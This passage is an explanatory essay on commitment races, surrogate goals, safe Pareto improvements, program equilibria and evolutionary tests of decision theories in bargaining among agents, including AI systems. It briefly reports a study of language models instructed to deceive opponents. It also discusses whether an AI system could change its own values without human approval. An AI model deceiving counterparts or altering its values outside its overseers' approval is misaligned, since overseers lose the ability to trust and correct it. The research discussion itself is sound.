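The agent refuses only as often as it must to make the demand unprofitable, which limits the damage when the two sides honestly disagree. If the demander believes he deserves 55, they still reach a deal about ten times out of eleven. The agent follows the same principle when it refuses a mechanical blackmailer 0.2% of the time.

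Whether the method is worthwhile depends on s, the share of demanders who have already committed to asking for 60 regardless of the response. Demanders who look at the response first will ask for 60 only if it gets them more than 50.

| Response to a demand for 60 | Against someone who committed without looking | Against someone who looks first | Better than always accepting if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
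| Always accept | 40 | 40 | – |
| Always refuse | 0 | 50 | 20% |
| Accept just under 5/6 of the time | about 33 | 50 | 60% |

Random acceptance does better than flat refusal whenever anyone has committed blindly, and better than giving in until such people are a majority. But someone who expected everybody to accept 40 may have committed to demanding 60 before he heard of this response. He gains nothing from his commitment, but the responder still loses about 17 compared with an even split. Random acceptance can prevent clashes only if demanders expect it before they commit.

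A CDT agent won't use the method once it has heard the demand, since accepting brings 40 and refusing brings nothing. But if it can easily bind itself beforehand, it will adopt the same rule as an FDT agent, because binding itself causes later demanders to ask for less. It has no such reason to adopt the rule for people who assessed it before it bound itself. The easier it is to make commitments, and the earlier an agent can make them, the less its results depend on which of the two theories it started with.

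Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, doubts that Yudkowsky's reasoning extends beyond simple games. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to build that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. An even split is the obvious standard when dividing 100, but real negotiators may disagree about what they are dividing and how much each option is worth to the other side. An agent then can't calculate how often to refuse. If one agent thinks it deserves 80 and the other thinks 50 is fair, more than a third of their deals fail. An agent could revise its standard after many failures, but others might then make deals fail on purpose to shift the standard in their favour.

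Dai finds it just as plausible that agents will try to win the race by any tricks they can think of, or will mix racing with trading. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution should have and could not derive one from first principles.

Kokotajlo suspects that there may be no simple rule like CDT, EDT or updateless decision theory that does well among many different agents that learn about each other and make commitments. Most humans might do better than the best such rule, because they have learned or inherited habits that protect them from exploitation. He hopes he is wrong. If he is right, an evaluator who compares only decision theories will leave out the best performers.

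### The limits of updatelessness

Some people expect very capable agents to avoid these races by being updateless. Martín Soto argues that updatelessness doesn't solve the problem, because an updateless agent's plan depends on the beliefs it started with.

Suppose an updateless agent starts out 90% confident that the other side will give way to a demand for 60 out of 100, and 10% confident that the other side has already committed to demanding 60. Always demanding 60 has an expected value of 0.9 × 60 = 54. A more flexible plan, splitting evenly with an opponent that would give way and giving way to one that has committed, has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49. The agent therefore chooses the first plan and sticks to it. If it meets another updateless agent with the same starting beliefs, both demand 60 and get nothing, although each followed the plan that looked best in advance.

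An updateless agent can still learn things, and Yudkowsky objects to describing it as afraid of information. In his view, it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the difficulty is deciding which information the agent's actions should depend on. If they depend on the other side's demand, the agent can avoid a clash, but the other side can exploit it by demanding more. If they don't, nobody can exploit it this way, but it will clash with anyone equally firm. The agent has to choose using its starting beliefs, and agents with different starting beliefs will choose differently.

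The same trade-off arises for facts that an agent could work out by thinking. Suppose someone will ask the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, he will give the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. Before it calculates the digit, the agent thinks both cases are equally likely and expects to gain $450 by being willing to pay. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, paying would only lose it $100. An agent that acts on what it has worked out therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit. But the digit might be useful for something else, and an agent that avoided calculations in general could do very little.

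Soto argues that others could still exploit an agent that learned everything and afterwards decided which facts to act on, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. Another proposal is that agents should be updateless about what they observe but not about what they calculate, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking. This works well if every agent does it, but an agent that commits before calculating what others will do could still take advantage of those that calculate first.

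FDT does not remove the problem either. An FDT agent needs some initial view of how its decision procedure affects what others do. If that view makes committing without further thought look best, the agent can end up in a commitment race just as other agents can. Soto thinks advanced AI systems will, more likely than not, fail to converge on one well-defined degree of updatelessness that lets them coordinate easily.

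An evaluator therefore can't give updateless agents a single score. With the beliefs above, an updateless agent gets 60 from everyone who waits and nothing from those who have bound themselves. An updateless agent that started with a 70% belief that the other side would give way would value the flexible plan at 47 and the demand at 42, so it would choose the flexible plan and get 50 from those who wait and 40 from those who have bound themselves. The agent that makes the demand does better than the flexible one only if more than four fifths of the people it meets give way, the same threshold as in the race.

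### Commitments that bind later

Another remedy is to give both sides time to notice a clash. Under one proposal, agents would register their commitments with a shared system that recorded their order, and no commitment would bind until a fixed period had passed. Before the period ended, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that registered later could make its decision depend on the other's.

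Suppose A registers a demand for 60, and B registers a demand for 60 a moment later without seeing A's. B can seal a decision to withdraw if A keeps its demand. A does keep it, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. The waiting period also gives them a chance to find a better deal than the ones they rushed to demand.

If B always gives way like this, d falls to zero. But racing also becomes safer, so everyone will race. Two equally quick agents will average 50, while a quicker agent will get 60 every time, so a ranking will mostly measure speed. B might instead keep its demand, hoping that a reputation for ruthlessness will make others back down in future. The system fails entirely if agents can bind themselves by some other means, and preventing that may be the hardest part.

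*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes instead that each side choose its demand carefully without looking at the other's, so neither has a reason to hurry. If the demands overlap, the agents destroy only part of what they are dividing. An agent that demands 51 of 100 points destroys whatever the other takes above 49, plus another half point for each point its own final share falls short of 51. If both demand 51, each ends up with 47.

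The second penalty is meant to deter gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70 at no risk. It would get 70 if the other agent had demanded only 30, and otherwise it would still get whatever the other agent had left. With both penalties, two agents that each demand 60 end up with 20 each, which is better than nothing but makes racing more tempting. In the division example, two racers would now average 50 − 30d, so racing is the better choice whatever the other agent does, as long as d is below one third.

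The post's author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment, to give way to anyone who committed to an ultimatum without foreseeing the exception. This avoids clashes with such people without encouraging them, since they didn't know about the exception. Every agent therefore has a reason to add it. But then those who commit in ignorance win, and the race starts again. The proposal also requires agents to think about what to demand without accidentally predicting what the other will demand, and the author had come to doubt that this is always possible.

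### Making clashes less costly

Agents could also keep their demands and make the clashes less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. The Center is a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems.

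Suppose a target loses 10 when it pays a ransom and 50 when a threat is carried out. If it gives in to four threats out of five, it loses an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per threat. Now suppose it acquires the goal of keeping a worthless vase intact, and becomes exactly as willing to pay to protect the vase as to avoid the original harm. If the extortionist loses 1 by smashing the vase and 2 by doing the original harm, he will threaten the vase, because he gets paid as often as before and loses less when the target refuses. The target still loses an average of 8 per threat in ransoms, but it no longer suffers the original harm.

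The target now also cares about the vase, so an evaluator who used its new goals would miss most of the improvement. As with the proud CDT agent, the evaluator has to judge the results by one fixed measure. By the target's original goals, a refuser loses nothing when an extortionist smashes a vase, so refusing is better than paying no matter how many threats refusers receive. But this holds only for extortionists who don't care which harm they threaten. A spiteful one will still threaten what the target originally valued, and the others will go back to doing so if the target starts refusing more often because only a vase is at stake.

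A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer set out in 2022. DiGiovanni informally describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair. For example, two sides could bargain as they otherwise would but promise to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if talks fail.

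*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agents that act through programs that can read each other. Each agent starts with a default program, such as "demand 60", and wraps it in a renegotiation program. The renegotiation program first computes what would happen if everyone followed their defaults. If all the agents have renegotiation programs that propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise each follows its default. An agent therefore makes the same demand as before and concedes nothing unless the other agents' programs propose the same improvement.

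The two sides could still disagree about which improvement to choose, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which both agents would choose to take part and would settle on the same improvement. That improvement leaves neither agent worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. If both demand 60, each would get at least 40 instead of nothing.

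The guarantee holds only if the agents' demands stay the same, and making clashes less harmful can lead them to demand more. Suppose d is 0.5 in the division example. An agent that expects the other to race gets 25 on average by racing and 40 by waiting, so it waits, and they share the full 100. If a clash instead gives each of them 40, racing gets the agent 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45 on average. It then races too, and they share only 90 on average.

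DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded 50 had it known that clashes would be harmful, meets only the first condition. Researchers haven't settled which condition the other side should insist on.

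The 2024 results also assume that agents commit independently of each other, although unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need this. Agents must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, since otherwise each might suspect the other of raising its demands. They must also not expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for arrangements that rely on promises people can check afterwards. In one version, the players promise in advance what each result of a substitute game will lead to in reality, and their representatives then play that game. Deciding whether a suitable arrangement exists can be computationally hard.

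DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center published in April 2026, is largely about keeping such arrangements possible. He expects AI systems to use them by default, but worries that an early mistake could rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against other dangers, but it would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to approve the change. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse hasty commitments that rule out these arrangements. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first such tests and describes progress as limited by the Center's very small capacity for this work.

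Holding out is much safer when both sides have renegotiation programs. Suppose an agent insists on 50 and meets a demander who committed to 60 without looking. Under the improvement that DiGiovanni and colleagues describe, the agent gets at least 40, which is what accepting would have given it. Against a demander who looks first, it gets 50. Refusing is therefore at least as good as accepting, however many demanders have committed blindly. Without the programs, refusing is better only if fewer than 20% have. If a demander who committed blindly has no such program, the agent that holds out still gets nothing.

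## When the other agents choose their theories too

Refusing a demand for 60 is worthwhile only if few enough demanders have committed blindly. So far we have treated that share as fixed, like the number of drivers on a desert road. But demanders also choose how to behave, based on the agents they expect to meet. They will make more demands if most of those agents give way.

The probabilities in the value formula over response rules are then no longer fixed, but depend on the mix of theories in the population:

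V(T | mix) = P(rule 1 | mix) × U(T, rule 1) + P(rule 2 | mix) × U(T, rule 2) + …

A single newcomer hardly changes the mix of theories, so they can still use the formula to choose one. If everybody uses the formula, the mix changes and its advice may become wrong.

### Yielders, bullies and firm agents

Suppose three kinds of agent meet in pairs to divide 100. Yielders concede 60 to bullies and split evenly with everyone else. Bullies demand 60, and two bullies who meet get nothing. Firm agents insist on 50. A bully that never adapts demands 60 even from firm agents, so both get nothing, while an adaptive bully recognises firm agents and demands only 50 from them.

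| One agent's payoff | Against a yielder | Against a bully | Against a firm agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielder | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Bully | 60 | 0 | 0, or 50 if bullies adapt |
| Firm agent | 50 | 0, or 50 if bullies adapt | 50 |

These are policies, and the same decision theory can lead to different ones. A CDT agent that cannot bind itself is a yielder, but an FDT agent may be any of the three, depending on what it believes about the other agents.

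With 60% yielders, 20% bullies and 20% firm agents, a yielder averages 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 48. The other scores follow in the same way. (In the population without firm agents, their score is what a lone newcomer would get.)

| Population | Do bullies adapt? | Yielders | Bullies | Firm agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% yielders, 20% bullies, 20% firm | no | 48 | 36 | 40 |
| 60% yielders, 20% bullies, 20% firm | yes | 48 | 46 | 50 |
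| 90% yielders, 10% bullies | no | 49 | 54 | 45 |
| 90% yielders, 10% bullies | yes | 49 | 54 | 50 |

Each kind of agent scores highest in some population. An evaluator who studied the population with 90% yielders would recommend bullying. But if half of those yielders followed this advice and became bullies, bullies would make up 55% of the population and score 27, while the remaining yielders would score 44.5.

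Now suppose the kinds of agent that score above average become more common and the others less common. With only yielders and bullies, the population settles at 20% bullies, where both kinds score 48. If bullies adapt and there are some firm agents, the firm agents increase relative to the yielders as long as any bullies remain. Bullies then have fewer yielders to exploit, and eventually nearly everyone is firm.

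If bullies never adapt, firm agents decline relative to yielders whenever bullies are present. But a bully entering a population without bullies scores less than 50 if more than one in six agents are firm, so bullying cannot spread there. The final proportions of the three kinds of agent can therefore be quite different depending on the starting proportions.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found something similar with language models that wrote programs to play on their behalf. They told some models to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Each model could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured the average payoffs for each pairing and calculated how the shares of the three types would change if successful types became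 more common.

In one game, the players collected coins on a grid and could take each other's coins. The plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest type or the deceptive type could become established, depending on the starting mix. The three instructions are not decision theories, and each pairing had only ten runs. But ranking the types by which one wins in the end would give one answer in the coin game and two in the prisoner's dilemma.

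### Picking a theory as a move in a game

When someone builds an agent, other builders can design theirs in response. If Alice's agent gives way to anyone who has visibly committed to 60, Bob has a reason to build a bully and make its commitment as obvious as possible. Alice should count this against her design, even if giving way is the best reply to every bully her agent meets.

One can analyse the choice of theories as a game. Suppose Alice and Bob each build an agent of one of the three kinds. A pair of agents is in equilibrium if neither builder would gain by switching alone. If bullies never adapt, a bully and a yielder are in equilibrium. The bully gets 60, more than it could get any other way, and the yielder gets 40, where either alternative would get nothing. Two firm agents are also in equilibrium, with 50 each. If bullies adapt, the first equilibrium disappears, because the yielder's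 builder would do better with a firm agent. In every remaining equilibrium, both sides get 50.

So the search for an equilibrium gives a clear answer when bullies adapt, but an ambiguous one when they don't. The answer becomes far more ambiguous when agents can make their behaviour depend on each other's in more complex ways.

### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, each player submits a computer program, which can read the other player's program before it chooses a move. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea back to a 1988 article by Howard. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this program:

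"If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

With the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example, each player gets 3. If a player submits any other program, the other player defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The programs therefore form a program equilibrium, a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz then proved a much more general result. Each player has a minimum payoff that they can get by replying as well as possible to whatever the others do. If players can reach an outcome by choosing their moves independently, at random if need be, and it gives everyone at least their minimum, then some program equilibrium produces it. In this equilibrium, everyone submits the same program, which lists the move each player should make and the harshest punishment for each player. The program compares the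 submitted programs, makes the listed move if they are all identical, and punishes anyone whose program differs.

In the earlier example of dividing 100, suppose each player names a demand and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100. Either player can hold the other to nothing by demanding everything, so the minimum is zero. An even split and a 90–10 split are then both stable, the latter because the player who gets 10 would get nothing by submitting another program. Even an outcome in which each player takes 10 and they waste the other 80 is stable.

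*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to commitments in general, such as contracts, advertisements and instructions to agents. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may also hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

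Conditional commitments can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other commitment itself, such as the text of the rival's advertisement, rather than on the resulting price.

They also allow joint lotteries. Suppose two players can fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight, and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Players who randomise independently, as Tennenholtz's programs do, can average at most 3.125 each if both are to get the same average. They could average 5 each by drawing lots over who relinquishes. They can do this without a referee if each picks a random number between 0 and 1 and they use the part of the sum after the decimal point to decide. Neither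 player can bias the result if the other picks fairly.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, with such lotteries, for any two-player game with finitely many moves, a single set of possible commitments is enough to make every achievable pair of average payoffs stable, provided each player gets at least their minimum. Players can still choose to play the original game without committing. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the theorem to players who have private information and can also commit to disclosing it.

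These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but they are a serious problem for ranking theories by their stability. In the split of 90 and 10, both players are making their best reply, so neither the agent that demands 90 nor the agent that accepts 10 would gain by switching theories. The same is true of two agents that waste most of what they could have had.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their players need a good deal of coordination. They compare the situation to an estate agent's office with many contracts lying about, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The two will probably choose the same contract if they can talk first, but it is hard to imagine them doing so if they can't.

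### Narrowing the list

Tennenholtz's programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so if one programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call his equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They instead study programs that run each other. Such a program responds in the same way to any two programs that behave alike.

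Programs can also look for proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses DupocBot, a program that defects unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Earlier work had shown that if the permitted length is great enough, two copies of DupocBot each find the proof and cooperate, although it may seem that each would wait for the other and both would defect.

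Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about what happens when DupocBot plays against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too, so it cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects. DupocBot therefore defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

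How a program reasons can thus matter a great deal against a particular opponent. But better programs do not remove the bad equilibria. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, two programs that defect whatever they read are still best replies to each other.

Making programs harder to read reduces the number of stable outcomes, though not always usefully. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes (setting aside random choices of program) are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. When two agents divide 100, secrecy rules out the wasteful outcome in which each takes 10, because either could ask for 90 without being noticed. But every split that adds up to 100 remains stable, because the best reply to someone who demands 90, for example, is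 to ask for 10.

### FDT against CDT in a simulated population

Competition might single out a theory even if stability cannot. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper simulated populations of FDT agents and rivals, hoping to dissolve some of the philosophical questions about what it means to be rational. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity, so the simulations mainly compared FDT with CDT.

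The first game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. CDT agents always defected, and a second type always cooperated. Before playing, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents knew the shares of the three types and cooperated only when the signal was "FDT".

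When each type makes up a third of the population, FDT agents average 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT agents exploit the unconditional cooperators almost as fully as CDT agents do, and they also cooperate with each other most of the time.

Topper then let 10,000 agents play for hundreds of generations. In each, about 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. FDT agents came to dominate, but they needed a signal that was right about 65% of the time. With a signal of 60% or less, they always defected and did exactly as well as CDT agents.

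FDT agents' success also depends on how common they are. If only one agent in a hundred follows FDT and the rest follow CDT, an "FDT" signal is right only about 15% of the time. FDT agents then defect and gain nothing from their theory. When Topper started the simulation with a large majority of CDT agents, FDT agents still took over, but only because the simulation kept changing a few agents' types at random. Without these mutations, the population stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent.

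The second game was Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. The predictor put the large prize in its box only if it expected the agent to leave the small prize behind on seeing both boxes full. FDT agents took over quickly, even when the population started with only CDT agents, when the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000 and the predictor was right 99% of the time. They took over quickly in three of six runs when the prizes were random and the predictor's accuracy was set randomly above 50%.

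In the third game, everyone guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the best guess was the one closest to two thirds of the average. With equal shares of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, CDT agents guessed 23.68 and FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

Much of this follows from how Topper modelled the agents. In the guessing game, CDT agents ignored other CDT agents when they estimated the average, because Topper saw no clear way for them to predict one another. Topper admits that this makes them rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to predict that others like it will guess as it does. If the CDT agents had done so, both types would have guessed 20, the correct guess, and FDT would have had no advantage.

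In the prisoner's dilemma, FDT agents that received the same signal always made the same choice, and they cooperated only when this was better for them than defecting. They otherwise acted like CDT agents, so they could hardly do worse than CDT agents. An EDT agent could make the same choices, as in the race to commit, so this game gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. The transparent boxes problem does give a reason, because an EDT agent that can see the large prize takes both boxes.

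The simulation's biggest omission is agents who can fake the signal. Suppose 45% of the population are FDT agents, 45% are ordinary defectors, and 10% are mimics, who always defect but send the FDT signal as reliably as FDT agents do. FDT agents still find it worthwhile to cooperate when they see the signal. They average 4.9 and ordinary defectors average 4.1, but mimics average 6.4. If mimics spread until there are equal numbers of all three, FDT agents stop cooperating and everyone gets 4. The simulation also had no bullies or other agents who treated FDT agents worse than they treated others.

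Topper's results therefore show that FDT does well among defectors and naive cooperators when people can read each other's dispositions moderately well and cannot fake their own. These conditions may hold in some human groups. Finding out how FDT fares among opponents who have adapted to it would take a different simulation.

### Can a theory be best whatever the others do?

Yudkowsky and Soares judge theories by their results in many different problems, with one agent or several. They note that a person could in principle outperform both CDT and EDT by switching between them at the right times, and they think this casts doubt on both as theories of rationality. To pass this sort of test, a theory has to do well against many kinds of opponents, including ones its inventors did not have in mind, though it need not do best in every population. For instance, when bullies adapt, a firm agent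 gets 50 from every opponent, so its builder need not know how common each kind is.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that success cannot pick out a decision theory in this way, because the dispute is about what it means to do systematically better under uncertainty. They consider several meanings of "winning" and find that each either permits a very wide range of behaviour or relies on further assumptions.

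One meaning is avoiding dominated strategies, those that one can be certain are worse than some alternative. Arguments of this kind show that a sensible agent must act as if it had some set of probabilities and utilities, but they don't show which probabilities it should have. Someone who demands 60 because they are sure that nearly everyone yields can avoid dominated strategies just as well as someone who holds firm because they expect bullies.

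Another meaning is having done well in the past. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that a good record is a reason for trust only if whatever produced it is also present in the new case. An evaluator who has watched firm agents do well against adaptive bullies has learned little about bullies who never adapt. Deciding whether the two cases are alike requires beliefs that can't be drawn from the record. In their view, those beliefs must ultimately rest on principles that people accept for other reasons, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgement where such principles don't settle a question.

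Their logic seems right. Someone has to choose the "wide range of opponents" for a contest, and filling it with stubborn bullies will make yielding beat firmness. Still, the choice matters only if the theories' ranking changes across the range, and testing many opponents is a good way to find out whether it does.

### Several updateless agents

An agent has the most difficulty forming beliefs about other agents when they are choosing their policies at the same time. Abram Demski, who has otherwise been sympathetic to updateless decision theory, came to think that it has no good way to handle multiple agents.

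An updateless agent has an advantage over agents that respond to what they see, but two updateless agents both try to settle their policies first. Demski compares this to two people who must coordinate by writing down their decisions simultaneously, without seeing each other's. Ordinary agents have the same difficulty, but they can use their experience of how others behave. An updateless agent must choose without using that experience, and it must choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing a single act.

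It might help if all the agents started with the same beliefs. Demski thinks it is reasonable to assume this for one agent coordinating with itself at different times, since it has only one set of starting beliefs. Separate agents may start with different ones. People share many beliefs, but mostly because they have long lived in the same world and learned about it, and an updateless agent sets aside what it has learned.

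Two people designing programs that read each other may both know Tennenholtz's theorem and want an even split. If each writes a program that cooperates only with its exact copy, they still need to write the same program, and the theorem doesn't determine which one. Demski suspects that agents can reach a good equilibrium only through something like learning. But learning doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium, because repeated play has its own folk theorem, which allows bad equilibria as well as good ones.

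Wei Dai agreed with much of this diagnosis. Dai added that any decision theory people come up with may have a flaw that others can exploit, or may cooperate or bargain badly, so it could be wiser for a very capable system to look for such flaws than to follow any particular theory. Another participant held that there is no best player of multiplayer games, and no best method for choosing a player, because which one is best depends on who else exists.

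Demski would still like a theory of games that identifies the best plan given an agent's uncertainty about other agents, and does not think updateless decision theory provides it. A single agent facing an uncertain world has a best plan given its uncertainty, even if no plan works best in every possible world.

### Rankings that do not need a single population

An evaluator can still rank some theories without knowing what everyone else has adopted. One theory dominates another if it does at least as well against every kind of opponent and better against some. When bullies adapt, firm agents dominate yielders, because they get 50 against bullies where yielders get 40, and the two do equally well against everyone else. This holds whatever the shares are, even as they change.

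Firm agents do not do better than yielders under every response rule. When bullies never adapt, yielders dominate because they get 40 and firm agents get nothing. An evaluator must also let each opponent respond to the policy being evaluated. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* pointed out that a strategy that looks dominated can still win if choosing it prevents the situation in which it would have been the worse choice, as refusing to pay does when an extortionist threatens only payers.

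Bullies neither dominate the other two kinds of agent nor are dominated by them, so the evaluator has to say which population the ranking is for, though not necessarily in exact shares. When bullies adapt, a bully scores more than a firm agent if yielders outnumber bullies by more than five to one, and less if the ratio is lower. A bully scores more than a yielder if that ratio is above four to one. Anyone with a rough idea of the population can work out the ranking from these two thresholds.

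Suppose the evaluator knows only that between 60% and 90% of the population are yielders and between 10% and 20% are bullies. The ratio of yielders to bullies could be anywhere from three to one to nine to one. Throughout this range, firm agents score between 1 and 2 points more than yielders, while bullies may come first or last. The evaluator can therefore rank firm agents above yielders but must leave bullies unranked. This ranking is called a partial order because it ranks some pairs and not others.

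Better information can complete the ranking. If at least 80% of agents are yielders and at most 10% are bullies, there are at least eight yielders for every bully, and bullies rank first, firm agents second and yielders last. That ranking is correct for an agent joining the population now. But bullies do so well in this population that other agents will probably start bullying too, and once there is more than one bully for every five yielders, firm agents will overtake bullies for first place.
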